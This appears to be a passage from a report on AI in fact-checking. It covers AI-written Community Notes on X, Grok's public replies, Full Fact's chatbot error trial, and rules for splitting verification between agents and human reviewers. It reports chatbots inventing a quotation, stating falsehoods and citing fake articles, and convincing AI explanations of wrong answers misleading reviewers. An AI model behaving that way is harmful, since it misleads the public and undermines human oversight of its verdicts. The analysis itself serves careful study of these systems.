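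The agreement rule makes published notes more credible to people who distrust fact-checkers, but on highly partisan subjects it can leave false posts without a note. An AI writer that learns from ratings could make this worse. If it predicts that one side will reject a correct note, its filters may discard the note before anyone sees it. Miller and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

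A wrong note can also please both sides if it has a clear tone, a respectable link and a plausible mistake, particularly if few raters open the link. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is encouraging, but the study covered one subject and predates the AI writers. The preprint includes no accuracy test of Community Writer's notes.

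Finding evidence was also harder than DiResta expected when she built her own AI writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. An election official might answer a rumour on Facebook, which the software cannot read, so it has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere. DiResta still approves each note before it goes to the raters.

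### X's control over the notes

Community Notes was supposed to move decisions about misinformation from X to its users. X now writes more than half of the notes the public sees. According to the Indicator analysis, it was not clear that X itself ran most of the successful AI accounts until the engineers' preprint and related material appeared.

The company has agreed to the same formal rules as everyone else. Miller and colleagues explain that Community Writer uses only the public interface and has to earn its quota. A new writer may submit ten notes a day. One with a "hit rate" of 10% may submit 50, and one with 20% may submit 500, where

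hit rate = (helpful notes − "not helpful" notes) ÷ all notes in the period.

X and outsiders follow the same rules, but X runs its own models and can search its own posts without charge, while outsiders have to pay for both. The cost of searching matters because posts on X are among the sources that notes cite most. X can afford 240,000 drafts a month, which few volunteers could. Only writers with a surplus of at least 100 helpful notes in the past 90 days can see ratings in real time and get the largest supply of posts, which gives successful writers a further advantage. Of the 65 accounts that started the qualifying process, 19 were still active when the engineers counted.

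DiResta and the Indicator journalists conclude that X has taken back much of the power it gave away. A company that writes most of the notes influences which posts get corrected and which sources the corrections cite. X's owner, Elon Musk, also helped spread the claims about the Los Angeles count, so whether his posts get corrected may depend on his own company's software.

There is also a good case for the system. The company can propose a note but can't publish it without the raters' approval. It has released Community Writer's code, and the algorithm and ratings data are public, so outsiders can check for bias. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. Notes also seem to work, since one study they cite found 46% fewer reposts after X attached a note.

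Some of that growth might have happened anyway, and AI notes may have replaced some human ones. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers. The engineers suggest that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and did not write their own. People may also have given up because Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes. Still, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI note at all, so people continue to write notes on posts that the software misses or avoids.

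Raters could reduce X's influence under the existing rules by rejecting poor notes. But they can't rate a note that X's software didn't write unless someone else writes it.

### Grok as a public fact-checker

When a user asks Grok about a post, it replies publicly within seconds, without anyone approving the reply first. Research that Wack and Warren cite counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The people asking Grok were more often Republicans, and those asking Perplexity were more often Democrats.

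The same research compared Grok-3 with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a slightly lower figure of about 54% for Grok's agreement with fact-checkers.

The 57.9% figure doesn't measure Grok's accuracy, because the professionals disagreed about the right answer on many posts. The similar figures also don't show that Grok is as good as a fact-checker, because they count every disagreement equally. Two professionals may disagree over whether a misleading post is "false" or "partly false", while a chatbot may misidentify the city in a video. A better test would use posts on which all the fact-checkers agree and record how serious each of Grok's mistakes is.

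Grok-3 is also well out of date. Newer models may agree with fact-checkers more often, but they still answer without an editor.

Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, which found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that receive Community Notes. Many of Grok's replies also reach only a small audience. A wrong reply may therefore mislead fewer people than a wrong note would, but fewer people can notice the mistake.

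### Full Fact's chatbot trial

In Full Fact's 2026 chatbot trial, a reporter finishing a fact-check wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. Full Fact put the question to the chatbots just before publishing the article and again afterwards.

The 39 major errors from the first five months are entries in a list, and one entry can cover several chatbots. Full Fact found 33 of them before publication and six afterwards. The 33 early entries contain 60 wrong answers:

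| Chatbot | Early entries in which it gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Grok gave far more wrong answers than the other models, but these counts are not error rates, and Full Fact doesn't confirm that every model was asked every question.

Most, but not all, of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok accepted a Manchester City Council notice about a lease as evidence that work on "Number 10 North" had begun before Andy Burnham's election as an MP. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. In support, it linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

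Publishing a fact-check improved chatbots' answers in many cases. Every chatbot that had presented the fake Ryanair picture as real gave a corrected answer afterwards. Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers about other claims and cited Full Fact's articles. A chatbot's accuracy on a viral claim can depend on whether a person has already checked it.

Five of the six later errors had also appeared before Full Fact published its checks. Two Gemini models, for example, still accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. The sixth error was new. Before publication, Grok had invented a quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Afterwards, it dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

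The companies' objections limit what the trial can show. Full Fact reached the models through an API, and both OpenAI and Google objected that most people use a different product. The difference could matter a good deal, because a consumer app may search the web or follow instructions that the API version lacks. OpenAI's complaint about links in the questions is also partly fair, because a model that can't open a link is being tested on whether it admits that, not on whether it can judge the picture. Readers paste links too, though, so the result is still useful.

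Google reported that its current website, unlike the older models in the trial, debunked the same claims. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. Fact-checks were already available by then, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published. X did not reply to Full Fact.

Full Fact is developing a benchmark for chatbots. Full Fact could answer the objections by putting every question to the public version of each product, attaching the actual file, saving the answer before the fact-check appears, and publishing the number of correct answers as well as the errors.

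### Chatbots with vetted sources

NewsGuard sells a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that avoids the open web. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*, reports that it draws on about 12,000 sources, chosen from more than 36,000 that the company's journalists have rated. The chatbot names the publishers behind each answer and also uses NewsGuard's database of debunked claims and 41 editorial safeguards. It became available in France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom in September 2026.

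Limiting a chatbot to a closed list of reliable outlets should keep out material from the Pravda network and most other imitation news sites. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because reliable outlets also make mistakes. In RealTiCheck's tests, a filter for mainstream news helped less than a filter for relevance. The listed outlets may also have nothing on a local event or a claim that is an hour old, in which case the chatbot needs to tell the user that it found no answer.

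The European launch included no accuracy figures. NewsGuard regularly publishes audits of other companies' chatbots, so it has a suitable method for testing its own product, but an outside test would be more convincing.

Some publishers have decided that restricting a chatbot's sources is not enough to make it suitable for public release. At the Reuters Institute's conference, Chris Moran of the Guardian explained why the paper had not released a public chatbot, even one that searched only its own archive. Its answers would draw on the paper's journalism, but no editor would have commissioned or checked them, and they would be different every time. Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checker, does offer the public a chatbot, Fátima.

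### Measuring accuracy in use

| Deployment | Who decides | What the published figures measure | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Verify | A journalist | Daily use and a few successes | Whether it reduces a newsroom's mistakes |
| vera.ai Assistant | A journalist | Requests, user satisfaction and the accuracy of some text labels | Whether users reach the right answer more often |
| Full Fact's software | A journalist | Sentences processed, organisations served and faster monitoring | How many important claims it misses |
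| Community Writer | Raters with different views | Helpful ratings, views and speed | How many published notes contain errors, and how many correct drafts it discards |
| Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini | Nobody | Requests, agreement with fact-checkers and lists of errors | The error rate of current products on the public's questions |
| NewsGuard AI | Nobody | The number of vetted sources | Its error rate, and how often it should have declined to answer |

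Like Caulfield's overnight run, most of these deployments have no published error rate.

Community Notes would be the easiest of these systems for an outsider to evaluate, because X publishes the notes and their ratings. If fact-checkers found factual errors in 20 of 400 randomly sampled AI-written notes rated helpful, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3% to 8%. At half an hour per note, checking the sample would take 200 hours, or about five weeks for one person.

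They could then check another 400 AI-written notes that never got enough ratings. If 15% of those contained errors, the raters would appear to be filtering out mistakes. If the rate was about 5%, as it was for the published notes, there would be little evidence that the rating system had made the published notes more accurate.

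## Dividing decisions between agents and people

Agents can do part of the work in every step of a check, but each step also includes decisions that a reporter or editor should make. The table shows one way to divide the work between agents and people.

| Step | The agent performs | The agent audits | The agent hands off | Trigger for the hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Searches several engines for older copies and existing fact-checks | Looks for a copy older than the one a colleague found | Searching private collections and asking the uploader for the file | No engine returns an older copy |
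| Technical evidence | Reads metadata, credentials and watermarks, and stores the raw output | Flags wording in a draft that goes beyond the results | Deciding whether to publish a detector score | Nothing else supports the score, or two tools disagree |
| Place and time | Proposes candidate locations and calculates the sun's position | Looks for a second place or time that fits | Making the final match | The newsroom wants to publish the location, or the picture has almost no clues |
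| Source contact | Researches the account and drafts questions | Compares interview notes with the file | Choosing whom to contact, approving messages and interviewing | The next step is an interview or a message that no editor has approved |
| Corroboration | Groups reports by origin and opens the decisive passages | Checks whether the sources in a draft share an origin | Phoning reporters and officials, and deciding how many sources are enough | All reports lead to one origin, or the text leaves their independence unclear |
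| Custody | Runs the software that captures, hashes and timestamps files | Looks for changed hashes and missing log entries | Signing certificates, testifying and approving uploads of private files | A hash no longer matches, the log has a gap, or a private file would leave the newsroom |

Ordinary software can test for many of these triggers, for example by counting the origins behind a draft. This is safer than telling the agent to ask for help when it is unsure, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

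### The cost of review

An agent can finish a check without setting off any trigger and still be wrong. A newsroom that produces hundreds of verdicts a day can't review them all carefully, so it has to choose. The choice depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the verdict is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers catch
- *C*, the cost of publishing an error
- *r*, the cost of one review.

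On average, a review saves *p* × *d* × *C*, so it is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *r*, which is the same as *p* > *r* ÷ (*d* × *C*)

Suppose an error costs €500 and a review costs €10. If reviewers catch every error, review saves money on average when the chance of error is above 10 ÷ 500 = 2%, so a person should read every verdict for which the agent's confidence is below 98%. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ (0.7 × 500) ≈ 2.9%, so review saves money only when confidence is below about 97%.

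The cost of an error usually matters more than the reviewers' skill in deciding whether a claim needs review. If reviewers are perfect and a wrong football score costs 50, review is worthwhile only when confidence is below 80%. If a false accusation of murder costs 50,000, review is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 99.98%, which in practice means always. Nobody can price such errors exactly, but an editor can sort claims into a few rough cost categories in advance.

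### When confidence scores are wrong

The rule takes the chance of error from the agent's confidence, so it fails if the agent is poorly calibrated. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 verdicts with 99% confidence, but 100 of them are wrong. Under the rule, nobody reviews them, and the errors cost 50,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost 10,000, and reviewers who catch 70% of errors would have prevented 35,000 of the loss.

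Good average calibration is not enough, because an agent can be overconfident about hard claims and underconfident about easy ones, and the two errors can cancel out. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found both errors in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, although the models they tested were still overconfident overall. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't solve the problem. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

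Evidence on how search affects agents' confidence is mixed. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so. It attributes the difference to search results being noisy, whereas code gives definite feedback. But Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1 percentage point with search and about 2 points without tools.

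Yang's result is weak evidence about difficult news claims. The model got 96.8% of the claims right without tools, so most of them were easy. It made two errors with search and three without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Confidence can also stay high on false statements within a longer text. In a small test of biographies, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found a mean confidence of 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, though the 0.83 is rough because only five claims were contradicted. The review rule would also send many correct claims to review, because the mean of 0.92 for supported claims is below the 97% limit.

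Asking a model how sure it is may be the wrong way to measure its confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports better calibration on three fact-checking datasets from a score that combines the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. That score was fairly well calibrated, though 50 runs take much more computation than one.

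A newsroom should test any confidence score on the kinds of claims it checks. If it checks 150 high-confidence verdicts and finds no errors, that is reasonable evidence that the true error rate for such verdicts is below 2%. At a 2% error rate, all 150 would be correct only about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰). Each language and type of claim needs its own sample.

### How reviewers respond to an agent's answer

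The review rule also requires *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, which depends heavily on what they see. Reviewers over-rely on an agent when they accept a wrong answer because the agent gave it, and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one.

Early experiments found both problems. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model identified 90% of false headlines, but its answers did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false. Jain and colleagues also cite an experiment by Si and colleagues in which showing people retrieved passages avoided over-reliance. Showing explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

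Newer experiments make more detailed comparisons of what reviewers see. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

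| What reviewers saw | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

Reviewers who had the AI explanation were the fastest and felt about as confident as the others, but they missed more than half of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so the study tested the effect of explanations that were convincing but wrong. A model free to disagree with the answers might have done less harm.

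If reviewers catch 40% of errors, the confidence limit in the review rule falls from 98% to 95%. Reviewing verdicts between those two levels would no longer be worthwhile, although their errors would do as much harm as before. It would be better to improve the review by showing reviewers the source passages.

The paragraphs led to more false alarms, which the simple rule doesn't account for. If reviewers reject 16% of correct verdicts and a second look at each rejected verdict costs 40, false alarms add about 6 to the average cost of a review. With a catch rate of 81%, review is then worthwhile below about 96% confidence instead of 97.5%.

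Jain and colleagues also found that showing people the evidence alone worked best. They had people rate 280 sentences on which their model was least confident. When the model was right, seeing its search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, seeing them did not measurably lower accuracy. Adding the model's reasoning and judgements raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

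Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is beside them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims with an AI verdict and two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. People relied on wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time and correct ones 73.4% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure. But only 55% to 57% of people with a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. Half the AI verdicts were wrong, which may have kept people more alert than a usually reliable agent would.

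People can also be too reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. Across the datasets, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would raise the average cost of review from 10 to between 12.2 and 14.9. The researchers calculated these results by combining existing judgements, so a newsroom should test the method on its own cases before adopting it.

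### Confidence-based hand-offs

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people should take over when a model is unsure. Their model alone rated 87.7% of 1,918 AI-written sentences correctly, while a majority vote of human raters got 80.6% right. Replacing the model's ratings with the human votes on the 280 least certain sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%. When the human raters could see the model's evidence, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

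The people were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences that were hardest for the model. On those, the unassisted majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. The comparison slightly favours the combined method because the researchers chose the confidence limit using the same sentences. Several members of the public rated each sentence, so the cost would be different in a newsroom.

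After the raters had more practice, giving them the uncertain cases still helped, but showing them the model's evidence no longer did. Showing them its reasoning, judgements and confidence made the raters worse. A newsroom should therefore repeat such tests as its staff and agents improve.

Reviewers also need to keep practising without an agent. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI lowered people's belief in false claims but built no lasting skill in recognising them. Reviewers whose newsroom gives them only finished AI checks may be out of practice when they have to investigate a difficult case.

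### What to put in a hand-off

A good hand-off gives the reviewer what they need to continue the check, without an answer that might influence them. An invented example about a video of a flooded hospital might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Open question | Does this video show flooding at St Anne's Hospital on 3 December? |
| Evidence for | The entrance and sign match a 2025 street view. A local station reported flooding on that road at 07:30 on 3 December. |
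| Evidence against | Trees in the video have leaves, but the same trees are bare in a verified photograph from 2 December. The hospital announced at 09:00 on 3 December that it was open as usual. |
| Tried without success | Reverse image searches for five keyframes on three engines |
| Not yet tried | Phoning the hospital and asking the uploader for the original file |
| Constraints | The editor wants an answer by 15:00. The uploader may be a patient. |

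Each piece of evidence should link to a saved copy and name its source. When Warren and colleagues left out the sources' names, people tried to guess the documents' reliability from their style and use of statistics.

If the agent concludes that the video is old, it should store that verdict but hide it from the reviewer until the reviewer has written down their own. The software can then show both. If they differ, a second person can decide, as Berger and colleagues suggest.

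Hiding the agent's verdict can make reviewers do worse when the verdict is right, since people in Jain and colleagues' experiment did better when they saw a correct full answer. But the agent hands over a case because it is unsure or lacks something, so its answer is less likely to be right. The agent's choice of evidence can also influence the reviewer, so the hand-off should give the reviewer access to the complete search log and the evidence the agent rejected.

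### Abstention and provisional verdicts

An agent that abstains often can look accurate because it answers only the easy claims. Its results should include both its coverage, the share of claims it answers, and its accuracy on those claims. Yang's agent answered 89 of 95 claims and got 87 right, so its coverage was 93.7% and its accuracy was 97.8%. The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 and also made two errors. In this small test, abstaining on six claims did not reduce the number of errors and would have given a newsroom six more claims to review.

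Readers may take "unverifiable" as a hint that a claim is false, although the six unanswered claims were evenly split between true and false. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 people in two studies check political headlines with GPT-5.1 chatbots. An "unverifiable" answer lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, by 0.49 and 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in one study and rose by 0.19 in the other.

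A newsroom that publishes an abstention should explain what is missing and add that the claim may still be true. If few people have seen the claim, it may be better not to publish anything. For every abstention, the newsroom needs to either name a person to continue the check or decide to drop it.

For breaking news, a provisional verdict is often more useful than silence. It should state when the last search was made, what evidence is missing and when the next check is due. For example, it might read, "At 14:00 we had found no evidence that the bridge collapsed. The city has not replied. We will check again at 16:00." The software should schedule that check and alert an editor if nobody completes it. A newsroom can also require stronger agreement among sources before publishing without review, as Arya and colleagues' adjustable thresholds allow.

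### Corrections and responsibility

A wrong verdict can lower trust in a true headline as much as a correct verdict raises it. In He and colleagues' two studies, calling a true headline true raised trust in it by 0.93 and 1.09 points, while calling it false lowered trust by 0.96 and 1.02 points. A correction should therefore appear wherever the original verdict did, including in social media posts and chatbot answers, and explain what changed.

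Agents create an extra problem because one fault can affect many checks. If an agent relied on a fake institute's website for one verdict, it may have used the same site for 40 others. The newsroom can search its audit trails for that site, mark the affected verdicts as under review and have a person recheck the most harmful ones first. Correcting only the verdict a reader complained about would leave the others online.

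The publisher remains responsible for an error, whichever model wrote the text. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), six interviewees held a human author or editor responsible for AI errors, mostly in hypothetical cases. But one journalist said that "with my pay and resources I can only verify so far". Another interviewee held management responsible but said it could not hire 15,000 people to double-check AI text.

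If a newsroom gives an editor an hour to approve 200 verdicts, it shouldn't blame the editor for missing an error. That leaves 18 seconds for each verdict, less time than people in Irons and colleagues' study took to judge a single short answer. The editor should have the time and authority to reject a verdict, and managers should be accountable for the number of verdicts they assign.

The record should also show what the person checked. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes this argument about AI-produced research, where a passed check certifies only what the software checked, which may differ from the author's claim. Similarly, "Reviewed by an editor" doesn't specify what the editor checked. A record such as "The editor opened all four sources and phoned the hospital" lets readers and colleagues judge how far to rely on the approval.

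### The case for wider automation

People ask for far more checks than fact-checkers can provide. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that more than 400 organisations publish about 110,000 fact-checks a year. X users sent Grok an estimated half a million requests in two months. Reviewing its answers at ten minutes each would take about 80,000 hours, or 250 people working full time for those two months.

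Other correction systems don't fill the gap. Wack and Warren found a visible Community Note on only 3.3% of the posts in their final sample. Community Notes can't display a note confirming that a post is true, and professional fact-checkers seldom publish such verdicts. Since about half of Grok's clear verdicts were "true", many people may be doubting accurate information that these sources are unlikely to confirm.

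Automation also saves time. A manual verdict can take hours or days, according to Arya and colleagues, and Caulfield reports that his agent saves hours. The time saved supports automating the research, but it is not evidence that the agent could publish on its own.

Agents could help most where there are no local fact-checkers, but the case for using them there is weaker if models handle the local language poorly. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* found that models did worse in underrepresented languages. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that methods for estimating a model's confidence were uniformly weak at separating true from false claims in languages with less training data. Using the model's stronger English evidence improved the results, but that may not help with a local rumour that nobody has reported in English.

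Even an imperfect agent may be better than no check. In the first study by He and colleagues, a chatbot would have needed to be right only about 51% of the time on true headlines, and 37% on false ones, to move average trust in the right direction. The actual chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time. These figures are based on American political headlines and give every error equal weight, although falsely accusing someone of a crime does much more harm than misjudging a quotation.

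### The case for human sign-off

Human approval helps only if the reviewer can find the agent's mistakes. Reviewers who see a convincing explanation may miss most of them, and sometimes people are less accurate than the model. Requiring a person to approve every verdict could therefore slow a newsroom down without making its work much more accurate.

Some work will still need a person even as models improve, such as deciding whether a story justifies the risk to a source, or explaining a decision to someone the newsroom has wrongly accused. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, accuracy also improved when people handled the uncertain cases. These are good reasons to require human approval for accusations, confidential material and claims that could endanger someone, however confident the agent is.

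Automatic publication is easiest to defend when an agent matches a picture and its caption to an existing fact-check of the same claim. The agent can link to that fact-check, and readers can compare it with the post. The match still has to be exact, because an old picture may come with a new claim.

A newsroom that allows this should review a random sample of the automatic verdicts every week, including those with the highest confidence. If it finds more errors than the review rule allows, it should stop automatic publication for that type of claim until it finds the cause.
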